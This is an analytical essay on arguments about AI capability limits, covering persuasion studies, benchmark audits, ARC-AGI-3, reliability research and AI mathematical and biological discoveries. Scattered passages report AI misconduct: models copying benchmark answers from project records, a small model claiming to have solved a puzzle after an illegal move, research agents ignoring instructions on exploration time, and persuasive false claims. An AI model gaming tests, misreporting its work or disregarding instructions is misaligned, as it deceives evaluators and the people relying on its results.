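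### Persuading voters and donors

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

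The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

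| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. It still beat them by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

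In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results don't meet the terms of the second prediction, because people give up nothing by changing their opinion of a policy and very little by giving away part of £1. Narayanan and Kapoor had already ruled out this kind of evidence in April 2025, when they discussed an experiment in which participants could give a £20 bonus to charity and pointed out that people often do this willingly. That was more than a year before Hackenburg and colleagues' results, so Narayanan and Kapoor weren't changing the terms to exclude them.

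But their reasons for the prediction look weaker. They listed persuasion among the tasks at which people are near the limit, and said that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas. In these experiments the AI shifted opinions about one and a half times as much as elite debaters, and its speed seems to be the reason. They could reply that the human persuaders weren't allowed to paste in text, so nobody tested people with simple tools, such as a file of prepared arguments. Such tools might close some of the gap in a text conversation.

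The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers detected no remaining effect on how much they gave.

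Nobody has properly tested the prediction as worded, and doing so ethically would be hard. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum post from May 2026, claims that the prediction is already failing and cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases don't compare chatbots with people, and con artists and cult leaders have long persuaded people to ruin themselves. The prediction also covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which leaves out much of what people fear. If an AI system tricks an employee into handing over a password, for example, he may think he is simply doing his job.

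### What the person adds

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. The forum post objects that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team of person and AI. The team can do as well as the AI even if the person contributes nothing and only copies its answers.

A more informative test is whether the team does better than the machine alone. In chess, teams did better for years. After losing to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted contests in which people and programs played together, and argued that such teams could beat the strongest program. By about 2013, according to the post, the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person can now do little better than defer to a chess program, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters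 in few real tasks. The post's counterexample is protein folding, where AlphaFold far surpassed earlier methods at a problem that doesn't depend on quick reactions. But biologists use AlphaFold as a tool, so the example also fits the view that AI extends what people can do.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in a 2024 review and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to improve on that benchmark when the person was better than the AI. They tended to fall short of it when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice. So people who use AI don't automatically match it, even when they could just accept its answers. People may still contribute something to forecasting. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI company Mantic, treats its system as another professional to consult.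 He thinks human judgement still has an edge on questions that take years to resolve, though good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

In his keynote, Narayanan described a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone, and said he thinks people can make sure they win. He compared future workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. He also said that a world where AI systems own and run companies would already be dystopian, even if their goals were good, and that people should use policy to prevent it. The outcome therefore depends partly on what people allow AI to do, and they could choose badly even if the argument about human ability is correct.

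### Whether AI is a technology like others

Some critics reject the comparison with electricity. The forum post argues that earlier technologies helped people to think and act, while AI can do the thinking itself. It adds that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. Another post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, and doubts that "normal" is the right word for such a system. Part of this dispute is only about the word, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. But electricity could not make a company's decisions, so its history is a weak guide to what will happen when machines can make them.

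The larger disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this will start within two to ten years and produce systems so capable that any list of things AI can't do will be irrelevant. In remarks quoted by O'Reilly in 2025, Narayanan said that he and Kapoor didn't expect self-improvement to be an exception to the usual patterns. He was more guarded in his keynote, where he called their framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

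He still doesn't expect self-improvement alone to bring superintelligence or put everyone out of work. A company could claim self-improvement when its model had only tried many small changes to its own design and kept the ones that helped, which programs have done for years. Replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide would be a far bigger achievement. He thinks AI will improve itself fastest in ways a computer can check, such as speed, and that a computer can't check creativity. He presents his explanation of why AI lags in creativity as a hypothesis.

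The condition makes his position easier to defend but harder to test. Anthropic's models have recently improved faster, and METR's researchers have already estimated that AI assistance accounts for most of the speed-up. Narayanan doesn't say how large a speed-up would count as a discontinuity, so it is unclear what evidence from inside the AI companies would lead him to give up the framework.

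## Whether higher test scores show general ability

People who extrapolate trends take rising benchmark scores as evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable in general, while Landgrebe and Smith take them as evidence that developers have become good at optimising for benchmarks. Either interpretation could be right for a given benchmark, so we need to know what makes a score good evidence of general ability.

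A benchmark score supports a claim of general ability only if the tasks are new to the system, the grading is sound, and success carries over to other work. Similarly, passing a driving test is good evidence that someone can drive if she hadn't practised on the exact route, the examiner marked fairly, and the roads were enough like the ones she will use later. Benchmark tasks are not new to a system if the questions or answers were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it makes scores too high. Bad grading can make them too high or too low.

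### What audits of coding and mathematics tests found

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real problems in open-source software. A model gets a description of the problem and the unfixed code, and its fix must pass tests that it can't see. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description.

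OpenAI audited only the tasks most likely to be flawed, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500. If no model could pass these honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. So the apparent slowdown may have come largely from the benchmark rather than the models.

OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and all three could reproduce details of some original fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited one fix, with exact line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The flawed tests lowered the scores while contamination raised them, and nobody can tell from a score which effect was larger.

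OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, based on a partly automated review that found 200 broken tasks and a review by engineers that found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

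The best model scored 80.3 per cent, so it must have passed many of the roughly 30 per cent of tasks that were broken. Some of these had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which raises scores. Models may also have found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

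In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of them. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched it in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4. The corrections can't explain most of this rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the top model at launch failed all of those, it would have solved only about 9 per cent of the sound ones.

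Landgrebe and Smith use the audit of SWE-bench Verified to argue that scores don't establish general ability. They add that some commercial models could guess wrong options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice tests, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. They also contrast scores above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with roughly 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro at its release, though they acknowledge that the newer tasks were harder. By the time they published this contrast in October 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had passed 80 per cent, though that score is hard to trust as well.

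Landgrebe and Smith concede that flaws in a test don't show that a model lacks an ability, only that the test can't establish that the model has it. This is right, and the audits also support it, since some of the flaws hid ability that the models had. Landgrebe and Smith's general point is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. The best reply is to test models on tasks their developers have never seen.

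### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, has built a series of such tests. It counts a system as an AGI only if it can learn every skill people can, just as efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes 135 small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, and have to work out how to win by pressing keys or selecting cells and seeing what changes. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

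The score measures how efficiently a system learns. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is

(h/a)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions is free.

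The best score at the release in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize stopped each run at five times the human number of actions. Even under the harsh formula, a system that finished every level just within that limit would have scored 4 per cent, so the models must have failed to finish most of the levels.

Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished, so its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that every person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

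Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, because ARC Prize suspects that developers beat its earlier tests by training models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The earlier tests represented colours as digits. When ARC Prize gave one to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly called the digit 3 green in its reasoning, although the instructions did not mention colours. A model can therefore be very familiar with a type of puzzle even if it has never seen that particular one.

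### Why one model scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly over the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8 per cent, Claude Opus 5 got 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra got 62.7 per cent in September. These scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra got 99.9 per cent with a different harness.

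The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, the model keeps the notes it chooses to write down but loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn and lost its record of the oldest moves as the game went on. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, lets a model use its developer's own memory features of this kind. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with it, even at the lowest reasoning setting.

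Using a harness to raise a score would be cheating if the harness contained hints about the games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game, but the model still scored zero on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. Astra's memory features are general settings of this kind.

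The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. But an inherent limit would apply to any AI system, including one with a good memory, so the higher score matters more to the question of limits. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

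It is less clear how far this success carries over to other tasks. Developers of the later models knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 and could have trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor there too, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that it would take detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks to judge how broad the gain was.

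That seems fair, and the smaller gain on Witness still counts. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. But the result refutes the view that AI systems can succeed only at tasks whose solutions they have already seen.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Researchers have also used puzzles to argue that AI systems have a reasoning limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models that reason at length before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks the shortest solution takes

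2^N − 1 moves

which is 127 moves for seven disks and 32,767 for 15. The models coped with small stacks but failed almost completely beyond about eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that they also produced less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard. Shojaee and colleagues then gave the models the method for solving the puzzle, and they failed at about the same point. They took this as a sign that the models struggle to carry out logical steps, and not just to find a solution.

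A sudden collapse is what we would expect even from a solver that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose it gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect solution is

0.999^(2^N − 1)

or 88 per cent with seven disks, 36 per cent with ten and less than 2 per cent with twelve. Nothing about its reasoning has changed between seven disks and twelve, except that it has to keep going for longer.

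*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) changed the task by asking models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy, so they evidently knew the method. This is a good reply to the claim that they can't reason about the puzzle. But writing a program is different from reliably carrying out each step, so anyone who needs a model to follow a long procedure without tools still has reason to worry.

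Models seemed to do worse on River Crossing, another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Models mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. A solver that got 99.9 per cent of moves right would almost never fail a puzzle that short. But the original test also included versions with six or more pairs that could not be solved with the boat provided, and it marked models wrong for failing them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* used only solvable versions, and models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks.

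Results on such puzzles depend heavily on the model. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, made an illegal move at step 23 of the seven-disk puzzle, carried on, and reported after 63 moves that it had finished. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a better guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Like the puzzle, they require planning many moves ahead, but the player must first discover the rules. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then a model of the moving guards, then a program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra's scores make it hard to argue that models of this type can't plan, though they don't show that it could write out 32,767 moves without an error.

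### The gap between capability and reliability

A system can be capable of a task and still fail at it often. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from average success. Suppose two agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time. One always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks, while the other has an 80 per cent chance on every task. If you pick a task at random and give it to each agent five times, the first will succeed all five times in 80 per cent of cases and the second in only 33 per cent. The first is much easier to work with, because you can learn which tasks to give it.

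Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running every task five times. If an agent's success rate on task t is p_t and there are T tasks, its consistency is

(1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it either always succeeds or always fails at any given task, and 0 if it has an even chance of success on every task. In the example, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. An agent that fails at everything would also score 1, so the measure means little unless you also know the success rate.

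The study also tested whether agents coped with faulty tools and reworded instructions, and whether they could tell when they had failed. It covered 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of tasks, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and the other, GAIA, requires searching the web and working with files. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

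Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Users need that distinction to know which answers to check. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

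These measurements explain how an agent can score well on a benchmark and still be a poor replacement for an employee, but they don't establish a permanent limit. Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, one of which had 26 tasks left after they excluded those with known errors. They tested one agent design on each set and didn't test Astra. If accuracy keeps rising, consistency must also improve eventually, because an agent that succeeds at every task every time is perfectly consistent. But an agent whose accuracy rises from 50 to 90 per cent can still fail unpredictably, and Rabanser and colleagues note that such an agent may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

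### Long tasks in open settings

Another way to test whether success carries over is to give an agent a real job. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks may overstate what agents can do elsewhere, because they favour tasks that someone can specify exactly and a computer can mark, and such tasks are easy to optimise for. Benchmarks also tend to give agents small budgets and little time, so they may understate what agents could do with more.

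Kapoor and colleagues propose giving agents a few long, messy tasks and closely studying what they do. In their first trial, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. It succeeded with one manual intervention, which they considered avoidable. Publishing an app involves accounts, forms and Apple's approval as well as code, so the trial is better evidence of useful ability than another coding score.

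A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. Repeating a long task many times is expensive, and judging the results takes people's time. Open-world trials are therefore most useful as an early warning. Finding out whether an agent is reliable requires repeated tests like those of Rabanser and colleagues.

### Results that would change people's minds

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that are continually renewed with material developers can't train on or optimise for. They think machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data, and they say *The Illusion of Thinking* already makes this obvious. Success on such tests should therefore count against their prediction. ARC-AGI-3's private games, which Landgrebe and Smith's paper doesn't discuss, meet part of this description because ARC Prize withholds them, but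 the set is fixed.

But the same paper confidently claims that nobody can design a test of reliability under changing conditions that doesn't become a target for optimisation. If so, any success can be attributed to optimisation, and the paper's prediction is much less risky than it looks. A riskier prediction would require naming a test in advance and accepting the result.

ARC Prize predicted that efficiency would continue to separate people from machines, and later reported that Astra had proved this wrong. It aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, which implies that the gap will have closed when nobody can devise a new test that ordinary people pass and AI systems fail. AI systems took about five years to do well on the first ARC test. Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on the second within 16 months of that test's release, and AI systems took about six months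 to do well on the third.

People who extrapolate trends should expect models to score well on the next test soon, too. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation, which may have no single correct answer to train models towards. If models made little progress on a sound test of this for several years, despite developers' best efforts, that would be good evidence against the prediction.

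Narayanan and Kapoor hold that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects on the world. They put more weight on whether agents work reliably outside tests than on higher benchmark scores. A large and lasting rise in consistency on open-ended tasks should therefore matter more to them than another perfect score on a set of games.

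## Whether AI systems can find what people do not already know

GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of each game in ARC-AGI-3, but the people who designed the games already knew them. Research is harder because nobody has the answer yet. Several arguments for limits imply that AI systems will fail at research, on the grounds that a system trained on what people have written should only be able to rearrange that writing.

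Whether AI systems can find something new depends on what counts as new. A system might find a new answer using existing methods, as a calculator does when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. It might invent a new method that others can apply elsewhere. Or it might identify a new question worth answering.

The arguments differ in what they rule out. Landgrebe and Smith think machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data, which seems to rule out new answers unless they resemble old ones. Lovelace's objection allows new answers, because people can order a machine to calculate them, but not new methods. Yiu and colleagues accept small extrapolations, such as fetching a taller ladder, but doubt that training on text can produce real innovations. Roli and colleagues' argument would rule out any method that needs a category the programmers didn't supply.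 Dreyfus thought people judge what is relevant by their needs, and Farrell and colleagues deny that large models set their own goals. If either is right, finding new questions should be hardest for machines.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence, because a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. Such a check doesn't show that the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed.

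AI systems have since solved problems that really were open. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove it and failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. But no one can tell from a single success how often such systems succeed, and AI companies had said little about how many problems they had tried.

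Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more systematic test. From the 652 problems still open in August, Bloom chose 68 that he considered difficult and important. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two of the problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

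Epoch AI also gave Astra extra attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is easy to state. Choose n positive whole numbers so that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number N can't get much smaller than this, so that

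N ≥ c × 2ⁿ

for some fixed c greater than 0. Astra's disproof means that no such c exists.

The three additional solutions each cost more than $300, so the fixed budget understated what Astra could do. Requiring Lean also makes the test harder. The unit-distance disproof takes 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. However, Astra failed in all 172 attempts at other problems. Epoch AI, which spent over $220,000 in total to get five solutions, called such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon".

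They soon became more common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant. The results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

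About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's release came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The only doubt about the correctness of these results is whether the Lean statement matches what the mathematicians meant. People need to check the others. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

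Opinions of the work vary widely. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a person who had produced the Riemann result would instantly win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell whether the model does well across mathematics or only on certain kinds of problem.

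It is harder to tell whether any of the methods are new. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results by Astra in August, experts traced key steps to existing work. One result settled a years-old question by showing that some groups (a type of algebraic object) lack a property called soficity. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the crucial step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Another of the ten used an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University without proper credit, and he accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising him. The unit-distance disproof is better evidence of a new method. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits it with inspiring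 further work, though OpenAI is not a neutral judge.

The October manuscripts may also contain new questions. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the problems, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed these problems itself. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked, according to Infobae, and it hasn't published the prompts. Even if the model did pose them, mathematicians would still have to decide whether the questions were worth asking.

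### Claude's enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

In biology, laboratory tests can check some of an AI system's answers, as Lean checks proofs in mathematics. Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Across 15 targets, more than 20 per cent of the designs worked, although the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90 per cent (Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*). Anthropic says that a typical success rate is 10 to 15 per cent. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*. The designs were new answers to a question that people had already defined.

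Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), and picked out 20 candidates for closer study. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

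Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort genes by features listed in advance, so they miss oddities nobody thought of. Their AI agent noticed the repeats by reading the DNA itself. New questions often begin with noticing something odd, and CRISPR research also began with an unusual repeat. But people had chosen which family of enzymes the agent would search.

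A scientist at the University of Copenhagen then cast doubt on whether Claude had done this independently. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched its work (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026). Anthropic stands by its claim. It acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but says Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as part of a larger system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, The Indian Express).

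Transcripts can show what an agent did during the search, but not whether its training had already taught it that these enzymes were interesting. Only Anthropic can check whether Claude's training data included anything from the Copenhagen team's conversations. OpenAI faces a similar accusation about the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas before it announced a solution in September. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A model can't recite a published solution if none exists, but it could still have learned unpublished ideas that researchers typed into a chatbot.

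Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a similar but distinct enzyme system (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*). So people would probably have found the one Claude found soon anyway, though the same is true of many human discoveries.

### Two research papers that their reviewers rejected

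Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that a computer can't mark. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for graphics chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

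They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the distribution-shift paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented chips and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents also started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the original authors had tried first.

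The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses didn't work out. The distribution-shift agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could exist, an inference that the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". The persona agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

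Both agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers caught many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach. They left more than half of the model budget unspent, ignored instructions about how long to explore, and exceeded the conference's page limit.

The persona paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, higher than for quality, clarity or significance. This suggests that the agents lacked judgement about evidence more than they lacked new ideas. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the problem a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion.

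Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Arvind Narayanan is one of the authors, and the team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence. But the reviewers' objections were specific, and a second run on the distribution-shift question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in similar ways. It used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had too little left to test its best one properly. Both models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so we can't infer from these results what Astra would do.

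### Search, checking and recombination

One explanation for the difference is that mathematics has an automatic check. Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, and makes n independent tries. If a program can recognise a correct proof, the chance of ending up with one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 independent tries have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Without a way to tell which try succeeded, the model would have to pick one at random, and its chance of being right would still be 1 per cent. In protein design, most attempts can fail as long as a laboratory finds the ones that work, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such way to check their attempts.

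Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, however. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so it wasn't relying on a lucky attempt. Trial and error within each attempt surely helped, but there are far too many possible proofs to try at random, so Astra must also have had some way to pick out promising ideas. And the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did have a rough check, because the AI reviewers kept identifying real faults, but the agents made poor use of it.

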